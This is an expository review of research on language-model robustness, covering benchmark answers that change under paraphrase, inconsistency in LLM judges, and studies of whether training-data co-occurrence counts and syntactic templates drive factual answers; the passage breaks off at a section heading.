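A judge can recognise that "fifty years" and "50 years" are the same answer. But if a model answers NBC to one wording of a question and ABC to another, even a perfect judge has to mark one right and the other wrong.

In the human check, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73 percent of questions had the same result every time. Hua and colleagues treat this as evidence of stability, and the standard is demanding, because one different result in 12 is enough to fail it. But the result changed at least once for the other 27 percent, even though nobody had reworded the questions. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma 2's result changed on 24 of the 50 questions.

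GPT-4.1-mini's 88 percent stability on SimpleQA probably makes the model look better than it is, because questions it gets wrong under every template count as stable. It got only 16 percent of the original SimpleQA questions right when Faghih and colleagues tested it.

Rewording the questions seems to lower accuracy more. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing ARC questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B by 6 to 10 points. Most of the answers that changed went from right to wrong, but a sizeable minority went from wrong to right. Some of the drop may come from paraphrases that altered a question's meaning.

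### How a steady average can hide changes

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two phrasings. If it misses the same 20 questions both times, no result changes. If it misses a completely different 20 under the second phrasing, 20 results go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so 40 change while accuracy stays at 80 percent. If the errors were independent, we would expect 32 changes.

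If a model answers a fraction *a* of questions correctly under one phrasing and *b* under the other, the fraction of answers that switch between right and wrong is at least |*a* − *b*| and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. Accuracy can therefore stay at 95 percent while up to 10 percent of answers switch, or at 50 percent while every answer switches.

Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4o on competition mathematics. It scored 79.2 percent on the original wordings, and the same when each question was scored by its most common result across wordings. But the two methods gave different results on 9.7 percent of the questions, half changing from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

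The standard deviations that Hua and colleagues report have the same limitation. Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, but its result changed on seven of the 50 questions that the students marked. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing results one question at a time. For each question, it averages the absolute difference in score between every pair of prompts, so gains and losses don't cancel out.

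### Is the judge itself stable?

Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions fixed for each benchmark, so their results can't show whether rewording those instructions would change the judge's scores. They repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly identical scores.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts when only the format of its answer changes. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict instead. Three is the middle of the scale, so the answers don't flatly contradict each other, though both are low for two descriptions of the same scene.

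To find where the difference arises, Feldhus and colleagues traced which internal components affected the verdicts of five open models. Numeric ratings and word labels shared a group of components in the middle and later layers, while separate late components turned the result into a number or a word. The researchers then copied the shared group's activations from a prompt that led to the top rating into one that would normally lead to "No" or another negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this made at least 99 percent of the verdicts positive on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it changed 97 percent on one task and at most about 5 percent on the others.

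Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the models form a stable judgement and that the inconsistency comes from the output stage. The evidence is strong for Qwen2.5-7B. They acknowledge that the shared components might depend on the format where the transfer failed.

Rewording a judge's instructions can also change which model ranks first. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ranked four models using five wordings of the same instructions. GPT-4o ranged from first to third when the judge assessed the correctness of answers to SQuAD questions, but the ranking never changed on one of the dialogue tests. The judges in this study mostly gave graded scores, whereas Hua's judge only decided whether an answer matched the reference.

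### Removing random disagreement

Random sampling can produce as much disagreement as rewording. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five identical runs scored 0.89 when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was close to zero, and 0.39 when it was 0.7. Rewording the instructions at the near-zero temperature averaged 0.40 in the paper's main results table, although its text gives 0.24.

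Researchers can measure this random disagreement by repeating the identical prompt, as in the bird flu test, and then subtract it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 judges, giving each item to a judge twice in each of two wordings. It subtracts the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings, so a negative result means that rewording reduced agreement. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, its ratings matched 79.2 percent of the time across wordings and 99.8 percent across repeats, so rewording reduced agreement by 20.6 points.

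Subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement across repeats can make a noisy model look stable. On the same task, DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 61.6 percent of the time across wordings and 67.0 percent across repeats. The difference is only 5.4 points, although the model was less stable than Claude Haiku in both comparisons.

Suppose a model answers yes with probability p under one wording and q under another. Its answers to the two wordings differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this average from the first probability gives the corrected disagreement, (p − q)². If rewording lowers the probability of yes from 0.9 to 0.6, the corrected disagreement is only 9 percentage points. If rewording lowers it from 1 to 0, the corrected disagreement is 100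 points.

For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where agreement between repeats is below 90 percent. Turning off the randomness avoids most of the problem. If that isn't possible, a researcher can run each wording many times and compare p with q directly.

Among the results that passed this threshold, rewording caused an average loss of 18.1 points for coherence ratings but only 5.7 points for yes-or-no verdicts on whether a statement was true. Hua's judge had an even easier task because it was given the correct answer, and its verdicts agreed closely with the students' (a kappa of 0.92). Instability in the judge is therefore unlikely to overturn Hua's main result, although it could greatly affect studies that use graded scores.

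### When the paraphrase asks a different question

A changed answer isn't an error if the rephrasing also changed what the question asks. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) includes a case in which "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" was rephrased as a question about the "geographical location" where they meet. Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence", which was counted as wrong because the expected answer was Khartoum. The answer was vague, but the new question no longer asked for a city.

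Another of their examples is a better test because both versions ask for the same information. They ask which actor played Newman in Seinfeld, and the new one explicitly asks for the actor's name. Llama 3.1 answered the original with "Wayne Knight" but the new version with "Jerry Seinfeld co-star," which does not name the actor.

Researchers can control for this by checking every paraphrase before using it. Similarity scores aren't enough, because the two Nile questions are very similar. Faghih and colleagues also required each version to entail the other. This should catch the Nile example, since naming the city answers the question about the location, but a correct description of the location may not name the city.

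Researchers can also test whether rewording changed a prompt's meaning by giving people the same reworded prompts. If it did, people's answers should change too. Subasic and colleagues had ten annotators rate material using the judges' reworded instructions. The annotators' agreement was 0.80, compared with the judges' average of 0.40. The human figure is normalised to a 0-to-1 scale, so the real gap may be smaller, but the result suggests that changes in meaning don't explain most of the judges' disagreement.

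### Measuring sensitivity without an answer key

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measure how widely a model's answers spread across rewordings, without needing to know which answer is right. They had models sort texts into classes using 30 wordings of the task description. If p(y) is the average probability of class y across the wordings and C is the number of classes, the sensitivity for one text is

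S = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C.

Sensitivity is 0 if the model predicts the same class for every wording and 1 if its answers are spread evenly over all the classes. With six classes, 29 matching answers and one different answer give a sensitivity of 0.08.

In one task, Errica and colleagues had models sort questions by the kind of answer they require, such as a person, a place or a number. Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.67 on "When did the Hindenberg crash?" and chose the correct class, number, with only 17 of the 30 wordings. The other most sensitive questions were also about dates. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates count as numbers, sensitivity on the Hindenburg question fell to 0.08, and the model was right with 29 wordings. Much of the instability had come from an unclear task, since the original prompt didn't specify whether a date was a number.

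Their second measure, also called consistency, differs from ParaRel's because it compares two texts from the same class. If a model, across rewordings, labels one text "number" 80 percent of the time and "description" 20 percent, and splits the other text evenly between the two labels, the distributions differ by 0.3 and the consistency is 0.7. High consistency with high sensitivity suggests that the same wordings cause the same mistakes throughout the class, which a better prompt may fix. Low consistency may point to a problem with the model.

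Errica and colleagues designed both measures for tasks with a fixed list of classes. A researcher would have to decide which differently worded answers count as the same before applying the sensitivity formula to open factual questions.

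## Do word co-occurrences in the training data cause the answers?

Word co-occurrences influence the answers but explain only some of the errors. BERT was about 19 percentage points more likely to answer with the object that appeared most often with a subject in the training text than with a comparable object that ranked second. But a model that always gave the most frequent object would give the same answer to every wording of a question, so co-occurrence counts alone can't explain why rephrasing changes the answer.

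### Why matching counts don't prove a cause

If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with Chicago, and Chicago is also the city that appears most often with Obama in the training text, the model may have ignored the word "born" and picked the city it associates most strongly with the name. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) start from this suspicion in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, but they point out that a match between counts and answers is only a correlation. A model that had learned which country Paris is the capital of would answer France, and so would a model that only counted names.

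The direct test is to change how often words appear together in the training data, retrain the model and see whether its answers change. If researchers rewrote the data so that Obama appeared most often with Washington, a model that relied on these counts would change its answer to Washington. Retraining a model for every such change was impractical in 2022, so Elazar and colleagues estimated from existing data what retraining would have shown.

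### Three shortcuts and their predictions

They tested three shortcuts a model might use: repeating the object from an exact sentence in its training text, giving the object that appears most often with the pattern, whatever the subject, or giving the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the pattern. The table shows how each shortcut should behave when one part of the question changes.

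| The model relies on | Paraphrase | New subject | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact sentence | Likely to fail unless the training text also contains the new sentence | Needs a memorised sentence about the new subject | Needs a memorised sentence about the new relation |
| The pattern's commonest object | Answer changes if the new pattern has a different commonest object | Answer stays the same | Answer changes if the new pattern has a different commonest object |
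| The subject's commonest object | Answer stays the same, right or wrong | Answer changes to the new subject's commonest object | Answer stays the same if the new question asks for the same type of thing |

If ABC were the network that appeared most often with Seinfeld, a model relying on the subject would answer ABC after both "originally aired on" and "premiered on". It would also answer ABC if someone asked which network had rejected the show.

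Answers that change when a question is reworded need a different explanation, one in which the wording matters. In one row of Elazar's data, a model completed "Jayapura is the capital city of" with Indonesia, but filled the blank in "The capital city of [Y] is Jayapura" with Nepal. The right answer in the knowledge base was Papua. The training text contained the first sentence with Papua in it, so the model hadn't memorised that sentence.

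Several associations may also act at once. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes an error as a contest between the associations that parts of a prompt have with the right answer and those they have with a wrong one. If Ψ(o, s) is the strength of the association between output o and part s of the prompt, and the two outputs are about equally common overall, the wrong answer wins when

Σ Ψ(wrong, s) > Σ Ψ(right, s),

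with both sums taken over all the parts. The strengths in this table are invented to show how rewording could reverse the result.

| Part of the prompt | Association with NBC | Association with ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Seinfeld | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| originally aired on | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| premiered on | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With "originally aired on", NBC scores 3.0 and ABC scores 1.5. With "premiered on", ABC scores 3.0 and NBC scores 2.5, although Seinfeld is still more strongly associated with NBC. On this account, co-occurrence counts involving the subject contribute to a changed answer only in combination with associations that depend on the wording. These might include links between sentence patterns and whole subject areas.

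### Estimating the effect without retraining

Elazar and colleagues first drew a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, facts about the world affect how often a subject and an object appear together. These counts and the available patterns affect the sentences in the training text, the text affects the model, and the model and the prompt together determine the answer. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it means one thing has no direct effect on another.

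The graph helps identify confounders, which are factors that affect both the proposed cause and the outcome. For the subject shortcut, the proposed cause X is whether an object ranks first among the subject's companions. The outcome Y is whether the model gives that object. The number of times the two appear together, Z, is a confounder because it affects the ranking and also reflects whether a real fact connects them. Backdoor adjustment compares cases with the same Z and then averages over all values of Z:

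P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z).

The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, as in an experiment, rather than observing that X equals x. Here is an invented example with 200 subject–object pairs and two levels of Z.

| Joint mentions (Z) | Object's rank (X) | Pairs | Times the model gives the object | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | First | 20 | 6 | 30 |
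| Few | Second | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| Many | First | 80 | 56 | 70 |
| Many | Second | 20 | 10 | 50 |

Without adjustment, the model gives 62 of the 100 first-ranked objects and 26 of the 100 second-ranked objects, a gap of 36 percentage points. But most first-ranked objects have many joint mentions, and the model gives such objects more often at either rank. Half of the pairs have few mentions and half have many, so the adjustment weights the two groups equally. The adjusted rates are 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 70 = 50 percent for first-ranked objects and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 percent for second-ranked objects, so the estimated effect of ranking first is 15 percentage points.

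Elazar and colleagues divided the counts into five ranges, the highest of which covered everything above 1,000. They compared each first-ranked object with the next most frequent one for the same subject and pattern. This worked well for the web browser Safari, which appeared with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, but less well for Paris, which appeared with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times. Both Paris counts fall in the top range, so the adjustment treats them as equal despite a tenfold difference.

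To estimate the effect of an exact sentence, the researchers held the triple, the pattern and the joint count constant. To estimate the effect of the pattern shortcut, they controlled for whether the complete sentence appeared in the training text.

### Questions that should have a different answer

A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" may have learned the fact or may be relying on the name Paris alone. To separate these possibilities, Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 anti-patterns for 35 relations. An anti-pattern takes the same type of object as the original pattern but expresses a different relation, so the right answer is likely to be different. For example, "[X] is the capital of [Y]" becomes "[X] is not the capital of [Y]", and "[X] was originally aired on [Y]" becomes "[X] was bought by [Y]".

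A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of" with France has ignored at least part of the relation. It may have relied only on "Paris", or it may have used "capital" but missed the "not". Earlier work had found that BERT handles negation poorly, so anti-patterns built on "not" can't fully separate these explanations. Anti-patterns with a different verb separate them better. In one example, a model answered Apple when asked whose product Safari is, but Boeing when asked whom it was sold to. Boeing is a strange answer, but the change shows that the verb affected the result.

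Some anti-patterns may also have the same right answer as the original pattern. For example, one anti-pattern for television networks is "Writers from [Y] wrote the series [X]", and a show's writers could well come from the network that broadcast it.

### How large were the effects?

Elazar and colleagues studied 32 models, including the MultiBERTs, 25 versions of BERT-base with different random starting points. They also trained their own RoBERTa on the same text as BERT (Wikipedia and a collection of books) because the original RoBERTa's training text wasn't public. The table gives the average effects in percentage points.

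| Model | Exact sentence | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.38 | 3.10 | 14.51 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Co-occurring with the subject more often than any other candidate in the training data raised an object's chance of being BERT-base's answer by an estimated 18.54 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues describe this as 18.54 percent of the model's predictions being based on the co-occurrence count, but a difference between two probabilities doesn't show which predictions, or exactly how many, were based on it.

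Two control tests support the subject result. An imaginary model that always gave the correct object scored only 0.23, so the effect doesn't arise simply because correct answers tend to have high counts. Untrained models all scored within half a point of zero. But on the pattern test, their scores ranged from −3.52 to 3.58, so ALBERT-base's 3.10 could be noise.

In BERT, the effect that predicts stable answers is the largest, and the pattern effect, which can make answers change, is smaller. In RoBERTa, the pattern effect is the larger of the two, even though the model learned from the same text, so the text alone doesn't determine which shortcut a model uses. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from an extra training task about neighbouring sentences, which BERT and ALBERT had but RoBERTa didn't. Heavier reliance on patterns would also fit the released RoBERTa's lower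 consistency on ParaRel, although that version learned from more text.

The effects differ greatly from the average in some relations. Across the MultiBERTs, the subject effect was 57.73 points for a product's manufacturer and 57.64 for the capital-of relation, but only 1.93 for place of birth, the relation in the Obama and Chicago example. This shortcut therefore had little measurable effect in that relation. For the capital-of relation, the pattern effect was only 0.41 points.

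### Unobserved causes and reasonable guesses

The estimates are valid only if the researchers observed and adjusted for every important confounder. Elazar and colleagues call this a strong assumption that nobody can test with the data. For example, a model might guess an Italian birthplace from the spelling of a person's name. People with Italian names also tend to appear in text with Italian cities, so a guess based on spelling could look like an effect of co-occurrence counts. The researchers did not estimate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to change the result, and left that sensitivity analysis to future work.

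Elazar and colleagues also answer the objection that guessing from associations isn't always a fault. If the training text never gave Enrico Fermi's birthplace, a model could sensibly guess Rome from his Italian name, and it would be right. A model that guesses about facts it has never seen can still have robust knowledge of the facts it has seen. But the facts in their test came from a knowledge base aligned with Wikipedia, which was in the training text, so they treat the effects as a failure to generalise from information the models had received.

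That reply is a fair judgement of the training but a less fair one of the guess. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not retain every fact it encounters. If it hasn't retained Fermi's birthplace, an association may be the best evidence it has left, and the problem is that it didn't learn the fact.

### Counts and errors in generative models

Later researchers found a similar link in models that generate text from left to right. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) reports tests of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models with up to 6 billion parameters whose training text, the Pile, is public. Kang and Choi counted documents that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, a looser measure than counting sentences. When the choice was limited to the objects of each relation, a program that always picked the object sharing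 the most documents with the subject got about 60 percent of the facts right, about as many as GPT-J.

In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer had a higher joint count with the subject of the question than the correct answer did. For example, GPT-J named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs, which had a joint count of 5,167 with Google and 1,744 with Nokia. It also named France instead of Belgium as the country where the film *La Promesse* was made, and the joint counts were 3,420 for France and 87 for Belgium. A preference for the answer with the higher count can't account for the other 62 percent of errors.

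For facts whose subject and object almost never appeared together, 95 percent of GPT-J's wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. This is partly because almost any wrong answer has a higher count than a right answer whose count is close to zero. The size of the counts is better evidence. In these cases, the wrong answers appeared on average in 26 percent of the documents that mentioned the subject, and the right ones in about 1 percent. GPT-J was choosing names that often appeared with the subject, which random guessing would rarely do.

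Larger models got more facts right, but accuracy still rose with the co-occurrence counts, including in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the training text of those two models, so Kang and Choi used counts from the Pile instead. Further training on facts didn't remove the relationship. When Kang and Choi left the most frequent pairs out of that training, GPT-J learned more of the rare facts in the training set but did no better on rare facts outside it.

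This evidence is correlational, and joint counts can't explain every difference between wordings. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that models readily recognise a fact with a frequent subject and a rare object but struggle with its inverse. The joint count of the two names is the same for both wordings, so it can't explain this asymmetry. The frequency of each name by itself might explain it, and that frequency correlated strongly with performance in OLMo, a family of models with public training text. Llama and Qwen models showed the same asymmetry.

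### Rewriting the training text

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment that had been impractical in 2022, on part of a training run. They used versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters and identified ParaRel facts that a model had learned during a short stretch of training. They then replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and repeated the stretch from a saved copy of the model. They replaced between 0.5 and 4.7 percent of the documents.

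Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always named the relation's most common object. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models no longer learned the facts, but this required replacing 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the documents. When the researchers instead moved documents with both names to an earlier stage of training, the models learned the facts sooner.

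These results show that the documents help cause models to learn the facts, but not that the models rely on co-occurrence counts. A document that mentions Paris and France may also state that Paris is the capital, so removing it would harm both a model that learns from such statements and one that counts how often the names appear together. The facts that the models still knew after the removal are also hard to interpret, because the models may have learned them from earlier text or by connecting information across documents.

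In a second experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, the spurious association is easier to distinguish from the right answer. In the sentence "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", the model has to decide whom "she" refers to. The usual gender of people in a profession shouldn't determine the answer. The researchers chose professions for which a model favoured the stereotyped pronoun, and swapped the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions. After retraining, models of both sizes relied less on the stereotype, which is direct evidence that they had used a spurious correlation.

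Experiments that retrain a model on altered data are becoming less compute-intensive. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run by making ten separate changes to the data and retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch.

### Do models outgrow simple frequencies?

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed models through training to see when they relied on how often names appear in the training text. They asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears more often in the text, but Brazil is larger. At each stage, they tested how well the frequency of the names, their order in the question and the true areas predicted the models' choices.

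During training, small models with 163 million parameters first chose the more frequent country name, then the name in a particular position, and finally the right answer. Swapping the order of the two countries changes a model's answer only in the middle phase. A model that relies on frequency alone gives the same answer in either order.

Chan and colleagues changed how often each name appeared in the training data and showed that the data caused the frequency phase. When all the names were about equally common, the phase nearly disappeared and the models learned the task sooner. However, the researchers had to select different passages to equalise the name frequencies, so other features of the text may have changed too. They also varied the number of training sentences that stated the comparison correctly. Models learned the task when these sentences made up 0.1 percent of the data, but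 not at 0.01 percent.

OLMo 2 went through the phases in the same order without any sentences added to its training data. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare areas, while the 32-billion-parameter model began to after about 400 billion tokens. Early in OLMo 2's training, name frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the test, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. Chan and colleagues didn't retrain OLMo 2 on altered data, so the causal evidence covers only the small models. Late in training, those models were still somewhat more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

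Later training seems to move models beyond simple co-occurrence counts on some tasks but not others. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that models learning from child-directed speech relied on co-occurrence at first, but that their later improvement no longer followed it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares OLMo 2 with simple models built from counts of its training text. When associating a year with a verb tense, OLMo 2 still gave answers that followed the distribution in the text.

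### Learning a sentence without learning the fact

A model that has learned only that certain words go together should answer direct questions about a fact but fail when it has to use the fact in another way. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) tested this with invented facts that no model could have seen before, for example that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion.

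One experiment used two kinds of training text. Narrative text stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. Referencing text linked the names through a temporary clue. For example, it might state that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. All three cities appear with France, so counting which names appear together doesn't reveal the capital.

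Zhang and colleagues then calculated two ratios. The comparison ratio is the probability of the right answer divided by that of a random alternative, for example Paris and London after "The capital city of France is". The negation ratio is the probability of Paris after that sentence divided by its probability after "The capital city of France is not". Both ratios should be high if the model has learned the fact. If it has learned only which words appear together, the comparison ratio should still be high, but the negation ratio should be close to 1.

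Models trained on narrative text showed the second result, even with the ten wordings. When trained on referencing text, the same base models did well on both measures, so the difference can't be explained by a failure to handle "not". The next table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B in percent.

| Task | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
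| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Combining two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The perfect score on direct questions fits the prediction that simple rewording doesn't change answers based on the subject's associations. The model failed more often when a question reversed the direction of the fact, offered a list of options or required a second fact. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, referencing text also raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy from 61.3 to 74.6 percent on questions that combined several facts.

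However, referencing text may also help models answer questions that combine facts, because predicting the colour of France's capital, for example, requires a model to connect two pieces of information during training. The study by Zhang and colleagues is also limited to additional training of existing models. When a model is trained from scratch, common facts appear in many more forms than the study's ten narrative wordings, so the model may learn them in a more usable way.

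### Tracing an answer to its source

Researchers can also search open training text for the sources of a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the 4.6 trillion tokens behind an OLMo model for exact matches with its response. The system finds the longest matching passages, keeps those with the least common words, and shows the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found documents containing the same words and gave the addresses of most of the web pages among them.

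An exact search of the training data is useful for checking a claim, but it can miss the reason for an answer. It finds repeated sentences, which have the smallest effect of the shortcuts in BERT. It won't find a document that states the same fact in other words, and a single matching passage doesn't show whether the answer came from thousands of other passages that mention the same terms together.

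Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of a response. The model might have written the same sentence about the Space Needle even if those pages had not been in its training data. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without them.

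## Do models link sentence patterns to subject areas?

Models can learn to link sentence patterns to subject areas when their training data contains such links. Researchers trained OLMo 2 on facts in which each relation had its own sentence pattern. Its accuracy fell by about half when they tested it with another relation's pattern. But the sentence was the model's only clue to which fact to give, so the fall may reflect successful learning more than a shortcut. There is weaker evidence that finished models such as GPT-4o answer from sentence patterns.

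### What counts as a sentence pattern

A program can find sentence patterns by tagging each word in a collection of text with its part of speech, such as determiner, adjective or noun, and searching for sequences of tags that recur. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, called these sequences syntactic templates and looked for ones four to eight tags long. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

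A template describes a sentence's grammar only roughly. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) point out in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* that "I liked the twist in the plot" has the same part-of-speech tags as "I ate the mango with a spoon" but a different structure, because "in the plot" modifies "the twist" while "with a spoon" modifies "ate".

To see where a model's templates come from, Shaib and colleagues listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences in a 10-billion-token sample of OLMo's training text. They found that 76 percent of the templates in model-written text appeared in the training data, compared with 35 percent of those in human-written text. OLMo learned the templates early. At its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, its average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) was about 200 on text that matched a template and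 about 500 on other text of the same length. So models pick up common sentence patterns and reuse them when they write, but these results don't show that the patterns affect which answer a model gives.

### Five versions of a question about Paris

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether models link templates to domains, the subject areas or tasks that prompts belong to. If most training questions with the template "adverb, verb, name, verb" were about geography, a model might treat the template itself as a sign to name a country. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues had studied different rules of thumb, which used grammar to guess whether one sentence followed from another.

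The researchers compared five versions of each prompt, which they illustrate with a question about Paris.

| Condition | Example | Keeps the template | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
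| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that relies on the question's meaning should answer France to the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions but not to the other two. If it relies only on the template, it should answer France to every version except the paraphrase.

But a model might also answer France whenever it sees the word Paris. To check this, the researchers put the same name into a template from another domain. They call the original pairing in-domain and the new one cross-domain. A model that relies on the template should do well in-domain and badly cross-domain, while a model that has memorised that Paris goes with France should do well in both.

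They define a template as spuriously predictive in a domain if it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole. This is nearly as broad as the definition by Gardner and colleagues, which counts every link between a single feature and the label as spurious. A model that learns that recipes contain far more imperatives than obituaries, for instance, has learned something true, and whether the link does any harm depends on how the model uses it.

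### What each explanation predicts

The researchers worked out what scores to expect from a model that relies on each kind of information. The table simplifies their taxonomy and leaves out the case of a model that hasn't learned the task at all.

| The model relies on | Exact | Synonym | Antonym and disfluent | Exact wording, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the question | High | High | Low | High |
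| A memorised pair, such as Paris and France | High | High | High | High |
| A memorised prompt | High | Low | Low | – |
| Words linked to a domain | High | High | Low | Low |
| A template linked to a domain | High | High | High | Low |

The last two rows differ only in the antonym and disfluent conditions. The prompts in these conditions keep the template but change the words, so only they can distinguish reliance on syntax from reliance on vocabulary.

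The formal measure in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* combines these conditions. For a domain d, it adds two averages:

R(d) = average M(e | p⁺) + average M(e | p⁻).

M is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer e. The prompt p⁺ keeps both the template and the meaning, while p⁻ keeps the template but breaks the meaning. The researchers call R the risk, although a higher value means more correct answers. They require high scores on the p⁺ prompts and a large gap between in-domain and cross-domain R.

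The separate scores are more informative than R because R is a sum, so it may not show which kind of prompt caused the gap. For example, a model that always answers correctly in-domain when the words are familiar, and never otherwise, would have an R of 1 in-domain and 0 cross-domain. This gap is large even though the model relies entirely on words.

### One template for each relation

The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, training the finished model further on new data, to deliberately link templates to domains. They used 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects from T-REx, which also supplied ParaRel's facts. The examples covered 17 relations about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had a single template, so "domain" in this experiment effectively means a relation, such as country or genre.

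The researchers made every template state only a vague link between subject and object, because wording such as "is located in" would reveal the topic. The template for countries was "[X] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [Y]", and the one for genres used "evidently shares an established relationship with".

The next table gives the accuracy of the Instruct versions, which had already had training in following instructions, in percent.

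| Model | Template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | In-domain | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1B | Cross-domain | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7B | In-domain | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7B | Cross-domain | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13B | In-domain | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13B | Cross-domain | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

On exact prompts, accuracy fell by 51, 41 and 54 percentage points when the template came from another relation. The falls were similar in the base versions, which hadn't had the instruction training. Across all six models, accuracy fell by an average of 51 points, with a standard deviation of 6.

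The paper concludes that neither model size nor instruction training reduces the reliance on syntax. This holds for the cross-domain drop, but larger models handled paraphrases clearly better. Compared with the exact wording, in-domain paraphrases lowered scores by 40 points for the 1B model, 17 for the 7B and 10 for the 13B. Larger models that had seen a fact in only one sentence pattern could usually still give it in another.

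*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports a similar trend from a different kind of experiment, where models learned artificial languages that break the rules of human ones. Larger models were less sensitive to disrupted syntax and relied more on meaning, while smaller ones such as GPT-2 depended more on grammar.

### Does nonsense still get the right answer?

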